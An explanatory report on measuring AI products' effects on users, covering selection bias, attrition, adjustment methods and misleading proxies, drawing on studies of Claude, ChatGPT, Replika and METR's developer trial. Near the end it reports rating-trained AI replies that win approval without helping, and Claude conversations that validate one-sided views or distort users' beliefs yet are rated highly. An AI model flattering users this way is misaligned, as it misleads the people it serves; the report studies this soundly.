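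Part of the contrast between how much and how deliberately people use AI may come from the way Anthropic measured them. It took the amount of use from its records but relied on people's own reports for both intentionality and wellbeing. Some people rate themselves highly on everything, which creates a correlation between any two self-ratings. When Anthropic allowed for this, the links with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear, but the other two weakened. The questions also overlap somewhat, since people who say they know their own minds are likely to say they use AI deliberately.

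According to Europa Press' *La forma en que las personas usan la IA* (2026), Anthropic says the study is observational and can't establish whether AI use affects wellbeing, wellbeing affects AI use, or something else affects both. In most of the explanations the company suggests, wellbeing affects AI use. People who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and people who feel disconnected from others may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. If this is right, telling habitual users to be more deliberate would not necessarily make them happier.

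The lack of a link with the amount of use makes it less likely that heavy use greatly harms most Claude users, but it is also hard to interpret. As with the British survey of workplace wellbeing schemes, equal scores could hide a benefit if heavy users would otherwise have been worse off, or a harm if they would have been better off. Anthropic also points out that more AI use may help some people and hurt others, which an overall correlation would not show.

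Some of the study's smaller results show how selection could bias the comparison in either direction. People who spent more time on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life and felt slightly more capable. Anthropic notes that people with high incomes may be both more satisfied and better able to use the tool heavily. Men who sought emotional support in a larger share of their conversations tended to feel less capable. The support might have weakened their confidence, or men who already felt less capable may have had more reason to ask for it. Anthropic found no clear link among women, but the difference between men and women was not statistically significant.

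Faisal reports that Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that Anthropic could easily have measured wellbeing with questionnaires that psychologists had already validated. Allem also doubted that the results apply to other people. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted Anthropic's conflict of interest but said that the findings fit his own observations. He thinks what people do with AI matters more for mental health than how long they spend on it.

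Anthropic accepts that its questions are a weakness, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). The company wrote its own scales, and their internal consistency (how closely the answers to related questions agree, from 0 to 1) was between 0.60 and 0.69. Measures this imprecise would make correlations look about a fifth weaker than they are, so a true correlation of 0.10 would appear as about 0.08. This could help hide a small link between wellbeing and amount of use, but not a large one.

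### An observational comparison inside a randomized trial

A randomized trial doesn't protect against this kind of selection unless chance decides how much people use the product. MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, then asked participants about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Comparing the assigned groups can show whether one version of ChatGPT leaves people lonelier than another.

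The trial assigned participants to groups at random, but they chose how much to chat, and those who chatted more had worse outcomes. The comparison of heavy and light users is therefore observational. Suppose that ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness, and that people having a lonely month chat for 20 minutes a day while everyone else chats for five. Random assignment would spread the lonely people roughly evenly across the groups, but within every group the heavy users would still be lonelier than the light users.

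The random assignment cannot easily show whether chatting for longer changes loneliness. Suppose people assigned to a voice chatbot talked for longer than people assigned to a text one. An analyst could divide the difference in loneliness between the groups by the difference in minutes, as in the instrumental-variables estimate. The result would be the effect of an extra minute only if the voice affected loneliness solely by making people chat for longer. This is implausible, because hearing a friendly voice could itself make someone feel more or less lonely.

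Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been less lonely without it. In a companion study, OpenAI combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys. The study's size makes chance errors small, but the people in it also chose how to use ChatGPT.

Some of the link between heavy use and loneliness may still be a real effect of use rather than selection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks and found a small fall in loneliness.

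### Who stays

People who give up a product usually disappear from surveys of its users. If they quit because it disappointed them, the surveys overstate how well it served everyone who started using it. This may have inflated the satisfaction scores of long-term ChatGPT users. Disappointment is probably the main reason people give up a general-purpose assistant.

The bias can also understate the benefit of products that people use to solve a problem, because some users leave once they have solved it. Imagine that 100 people start using a mental health chatbot with an average distress score of 15. Three months later, 40 of them average 8 and have deleted the app. The other 60 still use it and average 14. A survey of current users would show an improvement of only 1 point, but the average for all 100 people is 11.6, an improvement of 3.4 points.

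People can also drop out of a study while still using the product, and this attrition can bias the results too. Anthropic surveyed 624 of its original participants again in September 2026. Their life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships had not changed significantly, but felt capability had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. The largest fall was in how strongly people agreed that they were building new skills and knowledge. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, felt capability fell by 0.27, three times the overall fall. The overall intentionality score did not change significantly, though people agreed less strongly than in March that their use was a considered choice and that they controlled how much they used AI.

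Anthropic does not conclude from the fall in felt capability that Claude erodes people's skills, because it had no comparison group of non-users and did not test anyone's skills. Many young people start a course or a new job in September, which could make them feel less capable for a while. According to 凤凰网, changes in how much people used Claude did not explain the fall, and people who increased their use felt slightly more capable. That is weak evidence in Claude's favor, since people may use AI more when their work is going well.

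The 624 people are only 28% of the March group. Why the other 1,568 are missing depends partly on whom Anthropic invited. If everyone received an invitation, the missing people could include those who were busy, had lost interest in the study or had stopped using Claude. If the company invited only current users, the September results would by design exclude people who had quit. 凤凰网 lists survivorship bias among the limits that Anthropic acknowledges. The bias may have begun before March, because the first survey covered active users and so missed anyone who had already given up on Claude.

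With so many people missing, the direction of the change for the whole group is uncertain. If felt capability rose by just 0.04 points among the missing people, the average for all 2,192 would not have changed. If it fell by 0.2 points among them, the overall fall would be about 0.17, nearly twice the published one. The study therefore describes the people who answered twice fairly well, but provides little information about those who dropped out because Claude worked badly for them, or because it worked so well that they no longer needed it.

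*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of Character.AI users, was more careful in how it handled people who quit. It surveyed 1,182 users and invited everyone who had agreed to further contact to a second survey about a year later. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. The study kept them in its main analysis and recorded their level of use as zero.

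The 743 people who did not return differed from those who did. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them, and leaving Prolific has little obvious connection with using Character.AI. But people were also less likely to return if they had reported higher wellbeing in the first survey or had used the chatbots more intensively. Each additional standard deviation of wellbeing was associated with about 27% lower odds of returning, and each additional standard deviation of intensity with about 37% lower odds. If the study lost many people who were both happy and heavy users, heavy use would look more harmful among those who remained. The researchers applied a statistical correction for people's likelihood of returning, but acknowledge that it can't remove bias from factors they did not observe.

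People who used the chatbots more in the first survey tended to use them more a year later, and this continued use was associated with lower wellbeing. The links were small. Each additional standard deviation of intensity in first-survey use was associated, through later use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later. First-survey use had no significant link with later wellbeing once the analysis accounted for later use.

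Surveying people twice, a year apart, makes the study stronger than a single survey because it can account for how they felt at the start. But the crucial link is between continued use and wellbeing in the same second survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace time with other people, and heavier users did spend less time with others in person. However, the researchers measured in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not establish which change came first. Someone who moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might be unhappier, see fewer people and chat more with a companion, even if the companion was helping slightly.

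People who quit could produce the same pattern. Someone who made new friends during the year might feel happier and stop using Character.AI because she needed it less. Since the main analysis counted her as a non-user, her happiness would make continued use look harmful. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with only the 331 people still using the chatbots, so quitters alone probably don't explain the link. But people who kept using Character.AI could also have used it less as their social lives improved.

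## Can statistical adjustment remove the bias from observational comparisons?

Researchers who know how users differ from non-users can try to correct for those differences. If users of a chatbot tend to have better-paid jobs, for example, an analyst can compare well-paid users with well-paid non-users. This kind of statistical adjustment removes the bias from measured differences, so its success depends on whether researchers measured the differences that affect the outcome.

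### The case for observational data

AI companies have records of how very large numbers of people use their products. Analysing those records costs much less than running a trial and can take weeks, whereas the company may have replaced the model by the time a trial is finished. The records also cover people who would never volunteer for a study.

The case for using observational data is strongest for rare harms, because trials can be too small to detect them. Suppose a chatbot triggers a breakdown in one of every 10,000 users each year. A year-long trial that gave it to 1,000 people would have about a 90% chance of seeing no breakdowns, while a company with 100 million users would have about 10,000 in its records. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that assigned suicidal teenagers to a companion chatbot to see whether they got worse.

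Medical researchers face the same difficulties. *Reporting of Observational Studies Explicitly Aiming to Emulate Randomized Trials* reviewed 200 studies that used existing data to imitate a trial. In 16 of them, the researchers said a real trial would have been unethical. Others cited cost, rare outcomes or the years of follow-up needed. In 61, the researchers said a trial was possible, and in 22 of those they used observational data mainly to learn whether trial findings applied to a wider population.

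### How adjustment works

In the invented survey from the start of this report, users of an AI system rated their lives at 7.2 and non-users at 6.8, but the true benefit was 0.1. Suppose the other 0.3 points of the gap came from differences in pay.

| | Share of users | Share of non-users | Users' rating | Non-users' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-paid | 70% | 40% | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Not well-paid | 30% | 60% | 6.5 | 6.4 |
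| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 7.2 | 6.8 |

In each pay row, users score 0.1 higher than non-users. If the non-users had the same mix of jobs as the users, their average would be 0.7 × 7.4 + 0.3 × 6.4 = 7.1, and the gap would shrink from 0.4 to the correct 0.1.

Regression does this by fitting an equation such as rating = a + b × use + c × pay, where b is the estimated benefit. This is convenient when there are many characteristics, but the equation must also have the right shape. If satisfaction rises steeply with pay at first and then levels off, a straight line may leave some of the bias.

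Matching compares each user with a similar non-user. With hundreds of characteristics, almost nobody has an exact match, so analysts usually estimate each person's propensity score, the probability that someone with those characteristics would use the product. They then compare users and non-users whose scores are about equal. A 30-year-old programmer and a 50-year-old translator might both have a 60% chance of using a chatbot, and so be paired. These two people differ, but across many such pairs, the users and non-users have about the same mix of measured characteristics.

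Both methods need what statisticians call unconfoundedness. As Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, explain, this means that among people with the same measured characteristics, use is as good as random. In the notation used earlier, with X for those characteristics, the estimate of the benefit to users requires:

E[Y₀ | D=1, X] = E[Y₀ | D=0, X]

AI use can easily break this assumption. A company's logs may record that a student opened an AI tutor at 11 p.m. and stayed for 40 minutes, but not that she had just failed a test or that her parents had promised her a car for better marks. Her reason for using the tutor also affects her marks, and it is missing from X.

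The methods also need overlap, meaning that every kind of user has some comparable non-users. Overlap becomes harder to find as AI spreads. If nearly every programmer at a firm uses a coding assistant, the few who don't may work on secret projects or dislike new tools, which makes them a poor comparison group. X should also describe people as they were before they started using AI. If a coding assistant has shortened working hours, an analyst who controls for current hours will hide part of the benefit.

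Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose users' ratings rose from 7.0 to 7.2 over a year while non-users' ratings rose from 6.7 to 6.8. The estimated benefit is (7.2 − 7.0) − (6.8 − 6.7) = 0.1. Any lasting difference between the groups, such as users being more cheerful by temperament, cancels out even if nobody measured it.

This method assumes that without the product, users' scores would have changed by the same amount as non-users' (the "parallel trends" assumption). The assumption fails when people start using AI during a bad spell, because they would probably have improved more than non-users anyway, like the users of the useless app in the earlier example.

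### Reddit users of AI companions

Analysts can combine the two approaches by matching people first and then comparing how they changed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, using Reddit users who talked about Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They considered random assignment impractical and unethical for such a personal technology. Other researchers have since randomly assigned some ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants.

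They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their Reddit posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The three comparison groups were people who posted about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in general forums about films or cute animals. They matched Replika users with comparison users on posting habits, use of the 500 most common words, and earlier signs of depression, anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts, loneliness and grief. After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained.

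Software then estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness or other symptoms. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more that share rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

| | Chatbot forums | Voice assistant forums | General forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
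| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

All of these except the 0.28 are statistically significant. Replika users also began using more words about other people, which Yuan and colleagues count as a benefit. Some results depended on the method. In a simpler comparison of the matched groups, Replika users' anxiety was about 20% lower than voice assistant users', but difference-in-differences showed no clear change.

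The matching probably removed a lot of bias, because it accounts for whether people had already written about feeling depressed. Difference-in-differences also removes bias from lasting differences that don't appear in the posts. But neither method accounts for an unmeasured change around the time of the first Replika post. Someone whose partner leaves in March may download Replika in April and write about loneliness all summer. In the data, Replika would appear to have made this person lonely, even if it helped.

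Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such life events. They checked for parallel trends by looking at graphs of the year before the first post, and saw no systematic divergence between the groups. This makes a slow decline during that year less likely, but the graphs are smoothed and could hide a sudden change in the last few weeks before the post.

The date is also a problem because it marks a person's first post about Replika, not their first use. Some people may have used Replika happily for months and joined the forum only when something went wrong. When the company abruptly removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, many users were distressed, and anyone who joined to complain would be counted as a new user who was upset. The analysis also appears to include posts in the Replika forums, where people discuss companionship and loneliness. The software misclassified about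 10% of test posts, so a change of topic could plausibly produce a shift of half a percentage point.

The researchers interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, and the interviews make a real harm plausible. One participant no longer saw the need for friends because Replika was enough. Others used chatbots to rehearse difficult conversations with people they knew, so the interviews don't establish the average effect either.

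### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Sensitivity analysis asks how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain a result. In the simplest version, the hidden difference is a single event, such as a breakup, that some people experience and others do not:

bias = (share of users with the event − share of non-users with the event) × effect of the event

This bias would have to equal the whole 0.58 points for Replika to have had no effect on loneliness. The calculation below uses invented values for the effect of a breakup.

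| If a breakup raises the share of lonely posts by | Replika users would need to have had more breakups by |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 29 percentage points |
| 5 points | 12 percentage points |
| 10 points | 6 percentage points |

The last two rows seem quite possible, since people who join a forum about artificial partners may well be much more likely to have just lost a human partner. Bereavement, illness and moving to a new city could add to the difference. The result for suicidal thoughts is harder to explain away in the comparison with chatbot users. If an event raised the share of such posts by 5 percentage points, it would need to be 28 percentage points more common among Replika users than among chatbot users to account for the result. In the comparison with the general forums, a gap of 12 points would be enough.

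These calculations can't show whether the hidden difference exists, but they give critics and defenders something specific to argue about. They also require researchers to name what they might have missed. Only 37% of the 200 medical studies listed any potential unmeasured confounders (hidden differences that affect both use and the outcome).

### What happened when researchers checked adjustment against trials

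The most direct way to test adjustment is to take a randomized trial, set aside its control group, and see whether an observational analysis gives the same answer. *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) did this for an American program that gave temporary jobs to people who struggled to find work, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and women on welfare. In the trial, the program raised later earnings by $851 a year for women and $886 for men.

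LaLonde then compared the same trainees with people from two national surveys. The results for men were as follows.

| Method | Trial's control group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | +$886 | −$15,578 | −$8,870 |
| Controls for age, schooling and race | +$798 | −$8,067 | −$4,416 |
| Difference-in-differences | +$847 | +$425 | +$1,714 |
| Difference-in-differences, adjusted for age | +$856 | −$749 | +$195 |
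| All controls, including earlier earnings | +$662 | −$1,228 | −$805 |

Adjustment removed most of a very large bias, but an analyst who trusted the last row would probably have concluded that the program did nothing for men or made them poorer. The simple difference-in-differences estimates came closest. However, LaLonde argued that a careful analyst would have rejected them, because the trainees were younger than the men in the surveys and their earnings had dipped just before the program. The trainees' earnings would probably have grown faster than the other men's even without the program.

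Later methods did better on some of the data. Imbens and Xu describe how Dehejia and Wahba came close to the trial's result in 1999 by using propensity scores on a subset of the men with two years of earlier earnings data. Imbens and Xu tried ten modern methods on the same subset. With one survey, after they removed people without a good match, the estimates clustered around the trial's result of about $1,900. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative and had large chance errors, while the trial's result was $306. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most modern estimates were also negative.

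Without the trial, an analyst would not have known which survey gave the right answer. A placebo test checks for bias by estimating a product's "effect" on an outcome it cannot have changed. The training could not have affected earnings in 1975, before it began. Yet when Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings as the outcome, every method estimated a large loss, even with the survey that had given the right answer for later earnings. They warn that getting the right answer there may have given researchers false confidence.

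A study of lottery winners passed the same kind of test. It had data on six years of earlier earnings, which probably captured most of the differences between players. For an AI tutor, an analyst could check whether it seems to improve students' marks from the year before they started using it. The wellness program in Illinois would have failed the test, because its participants had lower medical bills before they joined and even a rich set of controls did not fully remove the bias.

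Passing a placebo test does not guarantee that an estimate is unbiased. LaLonde found a small group of women in one survey who had nearly the same characteristics and earlier earnings as the trainees. The comparison passed the available tests, and different methods gave similar estimates, but those estimates were about $2,100 too high.

### Thousands of variables on Facebook

A modern technology company has thousands of facts about each person, far more than the few LaLonde had. *Close Enough* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether adjusting for this much information removes the bias. The study used 663 randomized advertising experiments on Facebook and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of how people would respond to ads.

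Each experiment randomly assigned users to a group that could receive an ad or a control group that could not. The researchers ignored the control group and, among users who could receive the ad, compared those who saw it with those who did not. They adjusted this comparison with two methods, propensity score matching and double machine learning. The second method trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who responds, then combines them so that errors in either matter less.

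The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase in a behaviour caused by the ad. If 100 people would have bought a product anyway and 105 did so after seeing the ad, the lift is 5%.

| Outcome | Randomized trial | Matching | Double machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% |
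| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Adjusting with machine learning gave a less biased estimate than the unadjusted comparison about four times in five. But it removed at least 80% of the selection bias in only 20% to 42% of cases, depending on the type of outcome. Gordon and colleagues think missing data mattered more than the choice of model. Facebook picks ads in a rapid auction and does not usually keep all the information that determines the winner.

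These errors may exaggerate the problem for AI products. Facebook's system is designed to show ads to people who are likely to respond, whereas people choose an AI assistant for many reasons. Ads also have tiny effects. The median ad caused about two extra purchases or similar late-stage actions for every 10,000 people who saw it, so even a slight selection bias could be larger than the effect. If an assistant halves the time a task takes, the same amount of bias would matter much less. But Facebook had detailed records about the system that selected who saw each ad, while AI companies have little information about why a person opened a chatbot on a given day.

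### Better results in medicine

Adjustment has worked much better for some drugs. The RCT-DUPLICATE project used American insurance records to imitate 32 randomized drug trials, matching each trial's patients, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed. The correlation between the records-based results and the trial results was 0.82, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials*. It was 0.93 for the 16 studies that matched their trials most closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Slides from Duke-Margolis' *FDA Webinar on the RCT DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) give 0.80 overall and 0.94 for the close matches.

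Much of the disagreement seems to have arisen because the studies addressed slightly different questions. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results* (Heyard, Held and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 of the pairs and found that three design differences explained most of the variation beyond chance. Some treatments began in hospital, where insurance records did not capture them. Some trials made patients stop an existing drug when they joined. Some drugs worked slowly, so patients in ordinary care often stopped taking them before they could benefit. The last problem could also affect AI products, for example if a trial encourages students to keep using an AI tutor that most would otherwise abandon after a week.

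The project's results are encouraging, but its conditions were favourable. The team chose trials that looked feasible to imitate, and Heyard and colleagues note that the team decided what counted as a "close" copy retrospectively. The records also allowed a fair comparison between patients. Even when the original trial used a placebo, the team compared people taking the drug with people taking a different one, so both groups were under a doctor's care. Most AI studies instead compare users with people who may have had no interest in using an AI system.

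A wider review found weaker agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 pairs of observational studies and trials and found a correlation of 0.58 between their results. The correlation rose to 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the observational study copied the trial more closely. On average, the observational results were neither clearly too high nor too low. In cancer research, *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 studies met both of its criteria for agreement with the matching trial.

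Even these figures may overstate how well adjustment works, because researchers who already know a trial's result can, deliberately or not, favour the analysis that reproduces it. Only 17 of the 49 papers in the review by Wang and colleagues had publicly registered plans. The review also left out educational, behavioural and lifestyle programs because they are hard to standardise and measure, and AI tutors and companions have more in common with those programs than with heart drugs.

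### When adjusted estimates deserve weight

Adjustment is most credible when researchers know how people came to use the product. Suppose a call centre assigns an AI assistant to staff by office and seniority, and nobody can opt in or out. An analyst who has each worker's office, seniority and past year of results has measured nearly everything that decided who got the assistant. Adjustment is much less credible for companion chatbots, because people start using them for private reasons that also affect how they feel.

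The choice of comparison group can matter more than the statistical method. Evaluators should compare students who start using an AI tutor in October with students who start another kind of tutoring that month, since both groups wanted help at the same time. This would estimate the AI tutor's benefit over ordinary tutoring, which is often what a school needs to know. Measuring the outcome several times before tutoring starts also helps, because it allows better matching and a placebo test.

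An adjusted estimate deserves more weight if it is large compared with any plausible hidden difference, and if the researchers registered the analysis in advance. A claim that an assistant raises life satisfaction by 0.1 points needs much better data than a claim that it halves the time people spend on a task.

Evidence of a rare and serious harm deserves attention even when it meets few of these conditions. If people who use a chatbot for several hours a day have more psychotic episodes than similar people who don't, the illness may be causing the heavy use. But a trial large enough to find out may never take place, and a company could reasonably add safeguards while the cause is still uncertain.

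## Can ratings, engagement and reported gains rise without any benefit?

A randomized trial gives an unbiased estimate of a product's effect on whatever researchers measure, even if they measure the wrong thing. In the workplace wellness trials, health beliefs and reported habits improved but clinical measurements did not. This problem could be worse for AI products, because companies train their models on people's ratings, and that training can favour responses that earn high ratings whether or not they help the user.

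### What a valid proxy needs

A proxy is valid if a product's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. In the notation used earlier, S is the proxy and Y is the outcome. A trial that measures only S estimates E[S₁ − S₀], while the benefit is E[Y₁ − Y₀]. If the proxy is valid, an evaluator can work out the benefit from the effect on S, or at least tell whether the benefit is positive.

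A correlation with the outcome is not enough to justify a proxy, though people often defend proxies this way. Suppose two students practise for an exam, and an AI system helps with the practice questions but not in the exam.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker student, without AI | 50 | 50 |
| Stronger student, without AI | 70 | 70 |
| Weaker student, with AI | 70 | 50 |
| Stronger student, with AI | 90 | 70 |

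Whether or not the students have AI, the one with the higher practice score also gets the higher exam score. Yet the AI raises practice scores by 20 points and exam scores by nothing. The two scores are correlated because both depend on what a student knows, and the AI adds something to only one of them:

practice score = knowledge + help from the AI

exam score = knowledge

If having help also made the students think less about the questions, and this lowered their knowledge by 5 points, their practice scores would rise by 15 points and their exam scores would fall by 5. Even in a perfectly run trial, the proxy would then rise as knowledge fell.

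Practice scores would be a safe proxy if the AI could raise them only by increasing students' knowledge, and if it had no separate effect on exam scores, such as by making students overconfident. The best way to check is to run several trials that measure both scores and see whether products with larger effects on practice scores also have larger effects on exam scores. Even then, the pattern may not hold for a new product. For example, practice scores may have been a good guide to learning for decades, until students could get the answers from a chatbot.

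Counts of software output can also rise without programmers getting more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) discusses field studies, some of them randomized, in which AI tools raised output by 14% to 51%. Those studies counted lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes to a project. But AI can raise these counts by producing wordier code that does the same job, and programmers who use it may split one large change into several small ones.

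### Better work with AI, and worse work without it

A school experiment produced almost exactly the pattern in the invented example. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then took it away for an exam. About 1,000 students took part, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot, and another used GPT Tutor, which had safeguards meant to guide students without doing the work for them. PsyPost gives the results relative to students who had no AI.

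| | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students using GPT Tutor outscored those using GPT Base in both practice and the exam. Both groups also scored much higher than students without AI in practice, but neither did on the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base, the unrestricted version, as a "crutch". A school that looked only at homework marks would have seen a large improvement among the GPT Base students, who were learning the least.

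Newer experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people were randomly assigned to work through 15 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which would give them a solution if they typed "answer?". Everyone then faced the same problems without help. Those who had used the assistant did worse and gave up more readily. The control group had seen the correct answer after each mistake, so both groups had a chance to learn.

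In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game where the aim is to hold as many discs as possible. Players with an AI assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, against 21.5 for players without one, and rated their own performance higher. In later games without the assistant, their advantage was 0.25 discs (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09). That interval excludes a lasting gain of even a fifth of the 5.8 discs the assistant had added, though it does not clearly show that the assistant made players worse.

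Among the players who had the assistant, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Players chose how much to rely on the assistant, so this correlation doesn't establish that relying on AI prevents learning. Weak players may have followed the AI's suggestions more often, which would raise their assisted scores, while their unaided scores would have been low anyway.

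AI can also improve how people perform without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without, then take tests with no help. Students who had been given AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the tests and still had the advantage a week later, although their essays were hardly any better. In *One Click Away* (2026), a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, an AI tutor set up to coach students and withhold answers raised mathematics achievement by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

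Engagement, measured by the number of questions students attempt, can even fall as learning improves. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial with more than 6,000 middle school students. Those with an AI tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions but got more of them right. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students learned slightly more when the tutor took them through their mistakes and the software required three correct answers in a row on a skill before they moved on.

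Unaided performance is not the right outcome to measure for every product. A translator who will always have AI at work may care only about how good her translations are with it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and does not count this as a loss of power over one's life. Assisted scores are misleading when people use them as evidence of learning, or when the user will later have to work without AI or spot its mistakes.

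### Reported gains

When asked how much AI helps them, people can weigh everything that matters to them, but they can badly misjudge how they would have managed without it.

Becker and colleagues, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, tested it in early 2025. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, chance decided whether the programmer could use AI. Because the programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, splitting up the work or writing longer code could not improve the result. The researchers measured:

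change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed − 1

Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

A task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take an average of 119 minutes with AI allowed. A programmer who believed that AI had saved 20% would think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. The programmers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, but they were not bad at judging time in general. The 19% figure itself comes from how long they said they had spent on each task.

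The slowdown result is now dated, since the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that Anthropic has long since replaced. They also knew their large and demanding projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned that other programmers might well benefit and that later models might speed up even these ones, and METR ran another trial with developers in late 2025. The gap between perceived and measured time may have outlasted the slowdown, since better models do not obviously make people better at estimating how long their work would take without AI. But 16 people are a small sample for estimating how far users in general exaggerate.

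Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on an analysis that AI does not speed up, and 4 hours using AI to build charts that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. She has done 60 hours' worth of work in 24, so she could truthfully say she is 2.5 times as fast. But without AI, she would have skipped most of the charts and spent the time on the analysis. If the charts don't matter much, her work is hardly more valuable than before. METR therefore expects reported speed to overstate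 the gain and prefers to ask about value, though it admits that people find value harder to judge.

It also gives reasons to doubt even the value figures. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected or done different kinds of work. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of those invited by email replied, so the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI.

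The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial found that AI slowed programmers down. The two results are compatible because the survey covered different people, different work and a different kind of gain. METR thinks averages as high as those in the survey are not implausible for 2026. The survey makes it hard to believe that these workers get nothing from AI, but it can't show whether their gain is 20% or 100%.

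### High ratings for bad conversations

Rating a conversation is easier than estimating time saved, because the user only has to say whether the conversation was good. The rating can still be wrong if the conversation harmed the user in a way that felt like help.

Sharma and colleagues looked for potentially disempowering conversations among Claude users, meaning ones that could lead someone to believe false things, adopt moral judgments that are not their own, or act against their own values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing one side of an argument, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. An AI model classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI could seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations,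 according to Anthropic.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In all three categories, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Users generally asked for this kind of help, through questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely objected to the answer.

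The pattern changed when users seemed to have acted on what Claude told them. Conversations in which people had acted against their values, or on judgments that were not their own, got lower ratings than average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier often recognised these cases by expressions of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. A more informative exception is that people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy feels enlightened. Satisfaction ratings can't detect that harm, because users would have to know about it first.

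All of this evidence is observational. People who want validation may rate generously whatever they are told, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more balanced reply. Users also choose whether to click thumbs up or down, and Anthropic thinks the resulting ratings over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

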